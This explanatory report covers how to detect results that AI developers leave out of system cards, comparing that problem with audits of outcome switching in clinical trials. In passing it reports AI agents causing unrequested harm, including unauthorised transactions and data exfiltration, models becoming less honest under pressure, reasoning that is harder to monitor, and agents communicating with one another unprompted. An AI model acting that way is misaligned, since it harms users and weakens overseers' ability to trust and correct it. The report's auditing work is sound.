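# Detecting omitted evaluation categories in AI developers' safety and capability reports

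## What AI developers report and how a category can go missing

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the model's test results, the risks the developer sees in it and the safeguards around it. Some developers call it a model card. Regulators, researchers and businesses deciding whether to use a model rely on these cards, and for many tests the developer's figure is the only one published. The developer also chooses which figures to publish, so it can leave out a weak result without stating anything false. Readers then have to distinguish that omission from the many that mean very little.

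### Who writes a card, and what goes into it

Two system cards from the first week of September 2026 show what these reports usually contain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two levels of safeguards. It runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas: catastrophic risks under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, cybersecurity, the handling of harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, model welfare, and capabilities from software engineering to organic chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later as a web page. It includes sections on how the model responds to unsafe requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injection (instructions planted in a file or web page to redirect an agent), and on health, factual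 errors, and alignment.

Both companies publish unfavorable results about their own models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

The developer's staff run most of the tests, as Anthropic acknowledges. Outside testers contribute some passages, on varying terms. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. METR drafted a summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

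Cards also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September, correcting some health scores and removing a comparison plot that it thought confusing. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 records a new section on WebArena, a test of web browsing. Developers also publish some results in separate documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists addenda for later versions of its models alongside the main cards. Anyone who thinks a result is missing should first note which version of the card they have read and look for an addendum.

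### The five levels of a score

Whether a card is complete depends on the level of detail at which one checks it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) object to the habit of treating a result as only a model, a score and the name of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. They instead place every score on a path through five levels. Their worked example is the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

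| Level | Meaning | In the MATH example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks that measure the same thing or share a lineage | MATH |
| Composite | A named bundle that presents several benchmarks together (not every benchmark belongs to one) | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One evaluation with its own dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A subcategory within the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
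| Metric | The scoring rule behind the number | Accuracy |

The claim about "MATH" therefore rests on one subcategory of one version of the test. Splits matter just as much in safety testing, where a split is usually a kind of harm. Few benchmarks have documentation that makes it easy to trace a claim to the version and split behind it. Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark's documentation covered 10.7 per cent of the fields they looked for.

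A table in the Astra card shows how a report can be complete at one level but omit information at the next. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications and counted how often they caused harm nobody had asked for. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval.

| Outcome for GPT-6 Astra | Without policy | With policy |
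|---|---|---|
| Overall misaligned outcome rate | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Service disruption | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Destructive action, security weakening, circumventing restrictions (each) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI did print these rows, but if it had printed only the first, the card would still include the benchmark and a true score. Readers would learn that the policy helps, but not that it failed to reduce data exfiltration (the leaking of private data) in Astra. Astra's rate rose from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent, which may well be chance. But the same policy cut the rate from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent in the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so the lack of improvement in Astra is worth knowing.

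The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of split. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI publishes one score adjusted for length and one unadjusted. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the adjusted score rose from 56.5 to 57.0, while the unadjusted score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. A card that reported only one score would have shown either progress or decline, depending on which score it used.

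### How a category comes to be absent

Sometimes a category is missing because the developer never ran the test. In the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements do not cover how readily agents working for the same user in its coding tool, Codex, communicate with one another, although staff had noticed them doing so in internal testing.

Developers run other tests without publishing the results. In his blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described many tests without giving their results, and that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 did the same in several places. He mockingly paraphrased the developers as saying "we are not going to tell you the results". Readers of those cards at least know that the tests exist. If a developer runs a test and never mentions it, readers can't tell from the card whether it was run.

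An average can also hide a category, as it would have hidden data exfiltration in a shorter version of the table above. A developer may also replace an old test with a new one. OpenAI now reports Production Benchmarks, which it built from difficult examples in real use, because recent models had scored near the top of its earlier Standard evaluations. The new benchmarks may cover much the same subjects, but the old series of scores has ended, and OpenAI cautions against comparing figures across cards.

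Some reported results come from a slightly different version or setting of the model. Developers save many versions of a model during training, known as checkpoints or snapshots, and sell the finished model with several settings. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and capabilities at maximum reasoning effort. The safety scores therefore do not describe the model at its most capable. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) generally treated the safety results of GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with extra computation for each answer. It tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk. This is a defensible way to reduce testing, but it leaves some categories without a separate score for Pro.

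Developers also leave out some information for security reasons. A developer might publish its overall judgement of biological risk but withhold the breakdown showing which laboratory steps the model helps with most. The risk report that Anthropic cites in its Fable and Mythos card is public only in redacted form.

Finally, a developer may drop a test and explain why. OpenAI announced in the Astra card that it had retired two prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores had reached the ceiling. This is a declared omission, in which the developer states that a result is missing and gives a reason. In a silent omission, a result that readers had reason to expect is missing without any such statement. Almost every kind of gap described here can take either form. For example, replacing a test is routine maintenance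 if the developer notes the change, but otherwise it resembles what auditors of clinical trials call outcome switching. A declared reason can still be a poor one, but readers can try to check it.

### Expected, measured, unfavourable

Someone who finds a gap has to establish, in this order, whether there was good reason to expect the result, whether the developer measured it, and whether it was unfavourable.

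A category counts as missing only if the reader had reason to expect it, because the number of tests that a card does not contain is unlimited. It also depends on the reference list, which is the earlier or outside list the reader compares the card with. Mowshowitz remarks in *GPT-5.6* that much of what he finds in an Anthropic card is missing from an OpenAI one. Nearly every card has gaps when compared with a rival's. A developer's own previous card is a firmer basis for comparison, though still not a certain one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, has no heading for "Agentic Safe Completions" or "Static Jailbreak Evaluations", although the Astra card had both five weeks earlier. But the update covers different models, and results can move under another heading, so the change justifies only a closer look.

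Whether readers had reason to expect a result and whether the developer has one are separate questions. In an invented example, a company called Larch publishes refusal rates for six kinds of harm with its second model, but leaves out self-harm and publishes only the other five with its third. Readers had good reason to expect a self-harm figure, but Larch may not have one. Perhaps clinicians were still rewriting the test questions when the model launched.

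Now suppose a Larch engineer mentions at a conference that the self-harm test did run before launch. Nobody outside Larch knows the result. The model may have scored 71 per cent, or it may have scored 97 per cent and an editor cut the row because the company was planning a separate report on mental health. If an outside group instead finds that the model handles self-harm badly, that is evidence about the model, but it does not show that Larch had run the test and knew about the problem.

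A reader who is 70 per cent sure that Larch ran the test, and who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the score was bad if it did, should put the chance of an unpublished bad score at 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent. Even proof of a bad score would not explain why Larch left it out.

### Good reasons to leave a test out, and the incentive to hide one

Saturation is probably the most common good reason to drop a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gives scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Once a model gets everything right, the test cannot distinguish it from its successor. Developers can still report such a test, however. OpenAI thinks the differences between leading models on HealthBench are nearly at the point of being mostly noise, but it still published every version of the score for completeness.

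Contamination is another reason a result can go missing. If test questions or their answers were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization. After publishing the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic found that it had misdescribed the training data. The model had trained on both the public training set and the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Anthropic made the card more accurate by replacing the public test set scores with scores from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on.

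Some benchmarks contain errors that penalise good answers. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of a customer service test in which the expected response was to refuse to change a basic economy flight. Opus 4.5 found a legitimate way round the rule by upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights. A developer could reasonably leave out a score with this kind of flaw, but publishing it with an explanation of the flaw would help readers more.

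Cost is harder to assess. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* page, running that model on the firm's index of ten evaluations cost $8,708.20. That is very little for a leading developer, even multiplied across several models and settings. Tests that need people are harder to afford. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic on an exercise that used 16 participants in each of two scenarios, plus graders to rate the participants' reports. Few developers could repeat that for every minor release, and a fixed launch date limits what they can finish regardless of budget.

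Outsiders are least able to check a developer's claim that it omitted results because they contain hazardous detail. A table of the exact weapons-related tasks a model can help with could guide someone trying to build a weapon, and the developer cannot prove the danger without publishing the table.

AI developers have a conflict of interest when they report on their own models. The company that sells the model picks the tests, runs most of them and writes the system card, often for launch day. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, makes this point about Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5. He objects that the page answers a question that "nobody outside the company is in a position to check", though he does not think it dishonest. Careful wording does not remove the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model states that the model matches or beats two earlier models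 on all the cyber evaluations "we report", which would remain true whatever the company had left out.

Yet the same card contains much that a company trying to hide weaknesses would have cut. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5 did, mainly because of requests about illegal substances, and that it got worse on surveillance and influence operations in longer conversations. An average would have hidden these weak subcategories. Their inclusion shows that Anthropic publishes some unfavourable splits, but not that it publishes all of them. Some of the reasons a developer gives for a gap are also easier to check than others. Anyone can look up whether scores on a retired test had reached 99 per cent, but usually only the developer knows whether a test was too expensive to run.

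## How clinical trial auditors find missing and switched outcomes

Like AI developers, people who run clinical trials report on their own work and can leave out a disappointing result without writing anything false. Since 2000, statisticians have called this outcome reporting bias, which means using the results to choose which recorded outcomes to publish. Auditors of medical research have since developed several ways to find these omissions, which differ in what information they require and how much auditors can prove with them.

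### Registered outcomes, and the arithmetic of choosing late

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who receive a placebo or another treatment. An outcome is anything the investigators measure to make that comparison, such as the number of seizures in a month. The investigators judge the treatment mainly by the primary outcome, which they also normally use to calculate how many patients to recruit. Secondary outcomes are the other outcomes they planned to measure.

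Trial registries exist to fix these choices in advance. Before the first patient enrols, investigators enter the trial and its outcomes in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which records the date. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would stop considering unregistered trials in 2005. The law in the United States and several other places now requires registration too. Under CONSORT, a reporting guideline that 585 journals had endorsed by 2019, authors should report every outcome they specified and explain any change they made after the trial began. Investigators may therefore drop or replace an outcome as long as they tell readers, and it counts as outcome switching only when they don't.

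The reason for all this care is partly arithmetical. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a drug does nothing at all, and the investigators measure 20 independent outcomes. Each has a 95 per cent chance of correctly showing no effect, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

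1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the investigators had named a single outcome beforehand, the chance of a false positive on it would have been 5 per cent. On a two-sided test, half of the false positives would count against the drug, but with 20 independent outcomes the chance of at least one in its favour is still 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real outcomes tend to be correlated (patients who sleep better often report better moods), which usually makes a false positive among them less likely. A reader who sees only the one good result and does not know about the other 19 cannot correct for them. The same problem arises whenever an author chooses which noisy measurements to report after seeing the results.

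*How often are outcomes switched in clinical trials?* (Mahtani, 2016) describes a well-known case, Study 329, which compared the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo in adolescents. The protocol, the trial's written plan, named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and none of them favoured the drug. The investigators also measured 19 other outcomes, four of which favoured paroxetine, and the paper published in 2001 presented those four as if they had always been the main outcomes. In 2002 doctors wrote two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents. A later re-analysis found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and other serious harms, among the patients who took the drug.

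### How COMPare audited 67 trials

The most detailed public audit of outcome switching is COMPare, a project at the University of Oxford. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. Five medical students did most of the work, unpaid. They followed the same procedure for each trial:

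1. **Find the earlier list.** The team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If it found none, it used the registry entry, and if someone had edited that entry since, it went back to the last version from before the start date. COMPare's *FAQ* explains that a protocol published after the start did not count, because outcomes written down at that point are not pre-specified.
2. **List the outcomes.** A researcher copied every primary and secondary outcome onto a data sheet. Each time point counted separately, so pain at three months and pain at twelve months made two outcomes.
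3. **Match them to the paper.** The researcher read the paper and its appendices in full and searched for each outcome by meaning, since authors often reword their own plans.
4. **Count the differences.** The sheet recorded which planned outcomes were missing, which had moved between primary and secondary, and which reported outcomes were new. If the authors had declared a change, COMPare counted it as correct reporting and did not judge their reasons. If they had promised some outcomes for a later paper, COMPare left those out of the count.
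5. **Check, publish and write to the journal.** A second researcher verified the sheet, and a senior academic then repeated the extraction. The team put the sheet online and sent the journal a short letter.

Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. The letters stated facts and did not speculate about motives. Goldacre and colleagues later published the correspondence with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which includes a letter about a trial of nicotinamide for preventing skin cancer. The investigators had specified ten secondary outcomes, and the paper omitted six of them.

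Of the 67 trials, 58 (87 per cent) had discrepancies that called for a letter.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
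| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The team counted 756 discrepancies. Based on totals from Goldacre and colleagues, 386 were planned outcomes that the papers did not report, 365 were new outcomes that the papers did not declare as new, and five were outcomes reported at the wrong rank. Thirteen trials were missing a primary outcome. The team learned of only two mistakes in its sheets, although editors and investigators could inspect every sheet and had good reason to look for mistakes.

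The *New England Journal* papers in the table correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes but fewer than half of the secondary ones, so an audit of primary outcomes alone would have found almost nothing wrong. The subcategories of an AI safety test are more like secondary outcomes than primary ones.

COMPare's count shows that a result was due and did not appear. It does not show what the missing result was, or whether the investigators measured the outcome at all, since people abandon parts of their plans for ordinary reasons such as cost or a broken machine. Other researchers have tried to find out whether switching favours certain results. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier audits, in which a median of 31 per cent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those audits also looked at statistical significance and found that switching favoured significant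 results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because nobody could see all the results that the investigators had measured.

### What the editors and investigators answered

The five journals handled the letters differently. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20 letters, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* put both of its letters online immediately and issued a formal correction to one trial. *Annals* accepted all five online and printed two, but its editors warned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* published none. A deputy editor of the *New England Journal* wrote that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although it was on CONSORT's list of endorsers.

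Some of the editors' objections were weak. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said that papers had no room for every secondary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues replied that the same papers reported an average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes, and that an online appendix has no such limit. The *New England Journal* also said that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry. That is true, but the comparison can take up to seven hours. Few readers will do it, and most assume that the journal already has. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", because planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones. COMPare already allowed for this by counting every declared change as correct.

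Editors at *Annals* and the *New England Journal* also argued that the discrepancies did not affect the interpretation of the trials. Goldacre and colleagues accepted that not every misreported outcome would change a trial's overall finding, but thought that tolerating the practice gives cover to authors who mean to mislead. The editors' position also requires readers to trust the judgement of the people who left a result out, because nobody can tell whether a missing result matters without seeing it.

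The complaint that registry entries are often vague, mistaken or out of date is better founded. For one trial, the COMPare team itself found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. An auditor could have concluded that the paper had switched outcomes or that it had not, depending on which set they checked it against. The team said that authors should disclose such discrepancies in the paper. It added that *Annals* editors said they preferred to check against protocols, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial began.

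A dispute over a hepatitis C trial shows how hard it can be to match reported outcomes to the ones investigators promised. The *New England Journal* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment. For example, the editors said the paper did report patients' response to the drug at "week 4". The paper's figure came from the fourth week of a twelve-week treatment, but the investigators had promised a measurement four weeks after treatment ended. COMPare, which was judging its own work, concluded that the editors were wrong on all six points. It published the whole exchange so that others could check.

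Twenty teams of investigators answered the 23 published letters. Goldacre and colleagues analysed these replies in a companion paper, *COMPare*, also published in 2019, and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. Two replies nevertheless raised real questions. Investigators in a trial of blood pressure drugs said that they had settled their outcomes before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. If so, they could not have picked the outcomes on which the drug did best. COMPare's objection was about disclosure, because CONSORT asks authors to declare any change made after the trial starts, whether or not they have seen the results.

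The other team objected to COMPare counting time points as separate outcomes. It had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, and COMPare recorded 21 undeclared outcomes, which the investigators thought exaggerated the switching. COMPare's rule has a sound basis, because authors could otherwise choose the most flattering time point. But the total then depends on how finely the auditor divides the outcomes, so audits that divide them differently will produce different rates from the same papers.

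### Reading the history of a registry entry

Investigators can edit a trial's registry entry at any time, so the current entry may match the paper only because someone changed it to match. COMPare therefore used the version from before the trial, while many earlier auditors used the latest entry or did not say which version they used.

*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) measures how much that shortcut misses. It covers all 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017, that were registered in one of two databases, and that had been published by 2022. Software downloaded every archived version of each registry entry. Two reviewers compared the primary outcomes listed at the start of the trial, at its completion, when the results were published, and in the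 latest version. They called a change major if investigators had added or dropped a primary outcome or exchanged it with a secondary one. They called it minor if it altered only a detail, such as moving a follow-up from 24 to 48 hours. For a random sample of 292 trials, the reviewers also compared the latest entry with the published paper.

Investigators changed a primary outcome in the registry after the trial started in 23 per cent of the 1,746 trials, and 8 per cent of trials had a major change. The results for the sample were worse.

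| In the sample of 292 trials | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paper differs from the latest registry entry | 120 | 41% |
| Paper matches the latest entry, but an earlier version differs | 41 | 14% |
| Any change to a primary outcome | 161 | 55% |
| Changed trials whose paper mentions a change | 2 of 161 | 1% |

An auditor who looked only at the latest entry would have passed the 41 trials in the second row, even though 13 of them had major changes.

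Auditors can use the date of a change to help judge it. In 66 of the 1,746 trials, investigators made a major change while the trial was running, when a new outcome may simply reflect a practical problem. They made one in 49 trials between completion and publication, when they might already have seen the data, and in 36 after publication. Auditors cannot tell from the dates what investigators knew, but a change made after the results are in needs more explanation than one made in the first month.

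Holst and colleagues also reported how well their reviewers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.81 when the reviewers compared two versions of a registry entry and 0.46 when they compared an entry with a paper. It was lower for papers partly because some never identified their primary outcome, and because a list is much harder to compare with prose than with another list in the same format.

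### Outcome switching in registered cohort studies

Researchers now register studies other than randomised trials, and auditors check those too. In a cohort study of a treatment, researchers follow patients who received it in ordinary care, rather than assigning them to it, and compare them with patients who did not receive it. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, a recent study in the *BMJ*, screened 9,965 registry records to find and examine 124 cohort studies that researchers had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov within a month of starting.

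Researchers had switched a primary outcome in 60 of the 124 studies (48 per cent) and explained why in only two. They had omitted a planned primary outcome in 32 studies, demoted one in 32, and introduced a new one in 25, and some studies had more than one of these changes. The auditors could assess the direction of the change in the 57 studies whose published papers included results for the switched outcomes. In 44 of these (77 per cent), the change favoured statistical significance because researchers had promoted a significant result or demoted a non-significant one.

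This comes closer than COMPare's count to showing that authors respond to their results, but it is still an association across many studies and does not establish anyone's reasons in a particular one. The 77 per cent figure also covers only published results, so it excludes outcomes that authors omitted altogether, the category that matters most to a reader of system cards.

Rates of switching vary between audits, and much of the variation comes from how they define switching. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* found substantive changes in 51 of 54 trials, but the most common kind was a clearer or more specific definition of an existing outcome, which many auditors would welcome. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* looked at studies that track a health measure before and after a new policy or programme begins.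 Of 572 outcomes, 117 appeared only in the protocol and 56 only in the report. Another 165 planned outcomes each matched several reported ones, and an auditor has to decide whether the extra versions add helpful detail or were chosen because they were convenient.

### Comparing journals with the regulator's file

An auditor needs the missing results to learn whether they were worse than the published ones. For medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has them. A company that wants to sell a drug must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support its application, along with its planned analysis methods. It must later submit the raw data and the results from those methods, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses.

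In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these files to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. They extracted the FDA's verdict on each of 74 trials, involving 12,564 patients in total. They then searched for a journal article on each trial, matching by drug, dose, number of patients, length of treatment and lead investigator. When they found none, they asked the company, eventually by certified letter. They compared the result presented first in each article with the FDA's conclusion on the planned primary outcome.

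| FDA verdict | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, contrary to the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94 per cent) appeared positive, but in the FDA's files only 38 of 74 (51 per cent) were. Turner and colleagues also found that the drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the full file, making the published figure 32 per cent higher. The average in unpublished trials was 0.15.

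Both forms of omission contributed. Twenty-two trials with questionable or negative results were missing entirely. The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA highlighted a positive result in place of a primary outcome that had failed. Nine of them omitted the failed outcome, and two gave it a minor place.

This is much stronger evidence than a gap in a list, because the file shows both that the company measured the outcome and what it found. It does not show who was responsible for the omission, and Turner and colleagues said they could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the unfavourable results or journals had rejected them.

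In an update covering four newer antidepressants, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that authors had reported 7 of 15 negative trials (47 per cent) in line with the FDA, compared with 11 per cent in the older set. One of the remaining cases shows how pooling trials can conceal a result. Two trials of desvenlafaxine each failed on their primary outcome. Company-sponsored researchers published them together in one article, used a different method for handling patients who dropped out, and reported a significant combined result. The article disclosed the two failures on the fifth page of its results section.

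### Grading whether a missing outcome was measured

Most auditors have no such file. Kirkham and others at the University of Liverpool developed a method called ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials) for that situation. It is for systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the trials on a question and often pool their results in a meta-analysis. *Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) tells reviewers to begin with a grid with a row for each trial and a column for each outcome of interest. Reviewers then grade every empty or half-filled cell.

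| Grade | What the trial report shows | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | Authors analysed the outcome but say only that it was not significant | High |
| B | Authors analysed it but say only that it was significant | None |
| C | Authors analysed it but give too little data to use | Low |
| D | Authors analysed it but give no result | High |
| E | Authors measured it; they probably analysed it and left it out because it was not significant | High |
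| F | Authors measured it but probably did not analyse it | Low |
| G | No mention; they probably measured and analysed it, and left it out because it was not significant | High |
| H | No mention; they probably never measured it | Low |
| I | Authors clearly did not measure it | None |

The grid is useful because reporting one outcome can imply that a trial measured another. In a review of the epilepsy drug topiramate, 11 trials reported how many patients had at least a 50% reduction in seizures, but only six fully reported how many became seizure-free. The seizure counts needed for the first figure also provide the second, so Kirkham and colleagues infer that the other trials measured seizure freedom too.

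The method would also work for Larch, the invented company whose third system card lacked a self-harm score. A rater who had only the card would choose between G and H. Once the engineer mentions that the test ran, the choice is between E and F. But E and G each combine two claims, that a result exists and that the developer left it out because of what it showed. A reader of system cards should grade these claims separately.

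Under a companion scale for harms, if a trial report gives full figures for every other specific harm but does not mention one, raters may conclude that investigators looked for it and saw no cases, and rate the risk of bias as low. That makes sense where authors list only the side effects that occurred, but it may not carry over to AI. OpenAI's Astra card prints rows of 0.0 per cent, so a missing row in a card like that would not suggest a zero. The scale also treats the risk of bias as high for each specific harm if a trial report gives only a pooled total of adverse events, and this rule transfers more easily to AI.

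In the original study, *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials* (2010), Kirkham and colleagues checked the grades by asking trial investigators why data were missing. They say that the scale has high sensitivity, meaning that it catches most real cases of bias, though a sensitive scale can still raise false alarms. The raters suspected bias in at least one trial in 96 of 283 reviews, or 34 per cent. Kirkham reports in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials (II)* that, after adjustment for the suspected bias, eight of 42 meta-analyses with significant results would have lost their significance, and 11 had overstated the treatment effect by more than 20 per cent.

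In the topiramate review, the adjustment mattered most for side effects. The published data suggested that patients on the drug were 1.5 times as likely to have nausea and vomiting, with a range of uncertainty from 0.71 to 3.15, which is compatible with no extra risk. After adjustment, the estimate rose to 1.9, with a range from 1.08 to 3.59. The adjusted estimate depends on the grades being right, so it is best read as a test of how fragile the original conclusion was.

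Page, Sterne and colleagues later published *ROB-ME* (2023), a tool that applies similar reasoning to a whole meta-analysis. Its users choose the meta-analyses to assess and fill in a grid of the studies whose results are missing. They then consider whether entire studies may be missing, and answer questions to reach a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Cochrane's training slides, *Introducing ROB-ME tool*, advise more concern if the reviewers searched no registries, or if their search could find only studies that had reported the outcome. There is less cause for concern when the reviewers started from a set of studies they knew had begun, whatever the results.

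### What each method needs

COMPare's method and the registry audits both need a list of outcomes fixed before the results existed. The list needs a date that authors cannot alter, its earlier versions must survive, and its entries must be specific enough to show whether a published figure is the promised one. Medicine only partly meets these requirements. Goldacre and colleagues found a public protocol dated before the trial began for 29 of their 67 trials. In the *BMJ* cohort study, only 30 of 124 registry entries fully defined the primary outcome. An earlier version of that study, Song, Jespersen and colleagues' *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions*, found that researchers most often left out how they would summarise the results for each group. If an entry promises only "depression at one year", researchers can report an average score or the share of patients who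 recovered, whichever looks better.

Turner's method works only if someone other than the author has the power to demand a complete file and has obtained it. The FDA has that power because a company cannot market a drug without its approval. Outsiders must also be able to read the file. For the eight older antidepressants, Turner's team used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

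ORBIT can work from published reports alone, which makes it the easiest of these methods to try on a system card. It needs raters who know what studies of that kind normally measure, rather than a list or a file. The topiramate review used two methodologists and a clinical neurologist, who had a dozen broadly similar trials to compare. Safety tests for AI models change faster than methods of counting seizures, and if a single developer introduced a test last year, raters may not yet have a normal practice to compare it with.

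## Checking a report against an outside list of expected evaluations

COMPare's auditors could check each trial against outcomes that its own investigators had written down in advance. AI developers seldom publish such a plan, so readers of a system card usually have to use someone else's list and mark each item as present, partial or absent in the card. Anyone can do this on the day a card appears, without access to the model. The meaning of the marks depends on the list, since some lists name tests that a card should include, while others name details that should accompany any test, such as the number of questions.

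### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard, with 28 criteria in six groups, for reporting on benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers use these benchmarks to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

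| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker the test concerns; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; how the graders worked |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum score; uncertainty; number of runs |
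| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores on the same test, and who the people were |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Overall conclusion; what evidence would have changed it |

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues define what each level requires. For example, a developer gets half a point for printing one test question with a sample answer, even with the dangerous details blacked out. To get the full point, it must also tell readers whether the question is typical of the test.

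Information counts only if it is in the report, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. Developers can leave hazardous details out of the report without losing points if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. This gives readers some check on omissions made for security reasons.

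McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses the quality of reporting. A developer could earn full marks for describing a poor test or a dangerous model well.

### What three detailed reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before the standard existed. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests and recorded their reasons, although only one made the first pass through the Gemini report. All three authors then settled disagreements together and sent the scores to the companies for comment. They deliberately chose companies with comparatively detailed reports, so their results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

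Some criteria are alternatives (for example, a test is graded by either humans or a model), which leaves 23 in the main tally. Of these, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Individual tests met fewer. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and Google's best met 5 of 19. One OpenAI test of laboratory protocols met 11 of 20, but its set of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22.

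The seven criteria that nobody met include sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, described a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge without showing any of the questions, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall or planning. Missing elicitation details matter because a low score may mean only that the testers did not try very hard to get a higher one.

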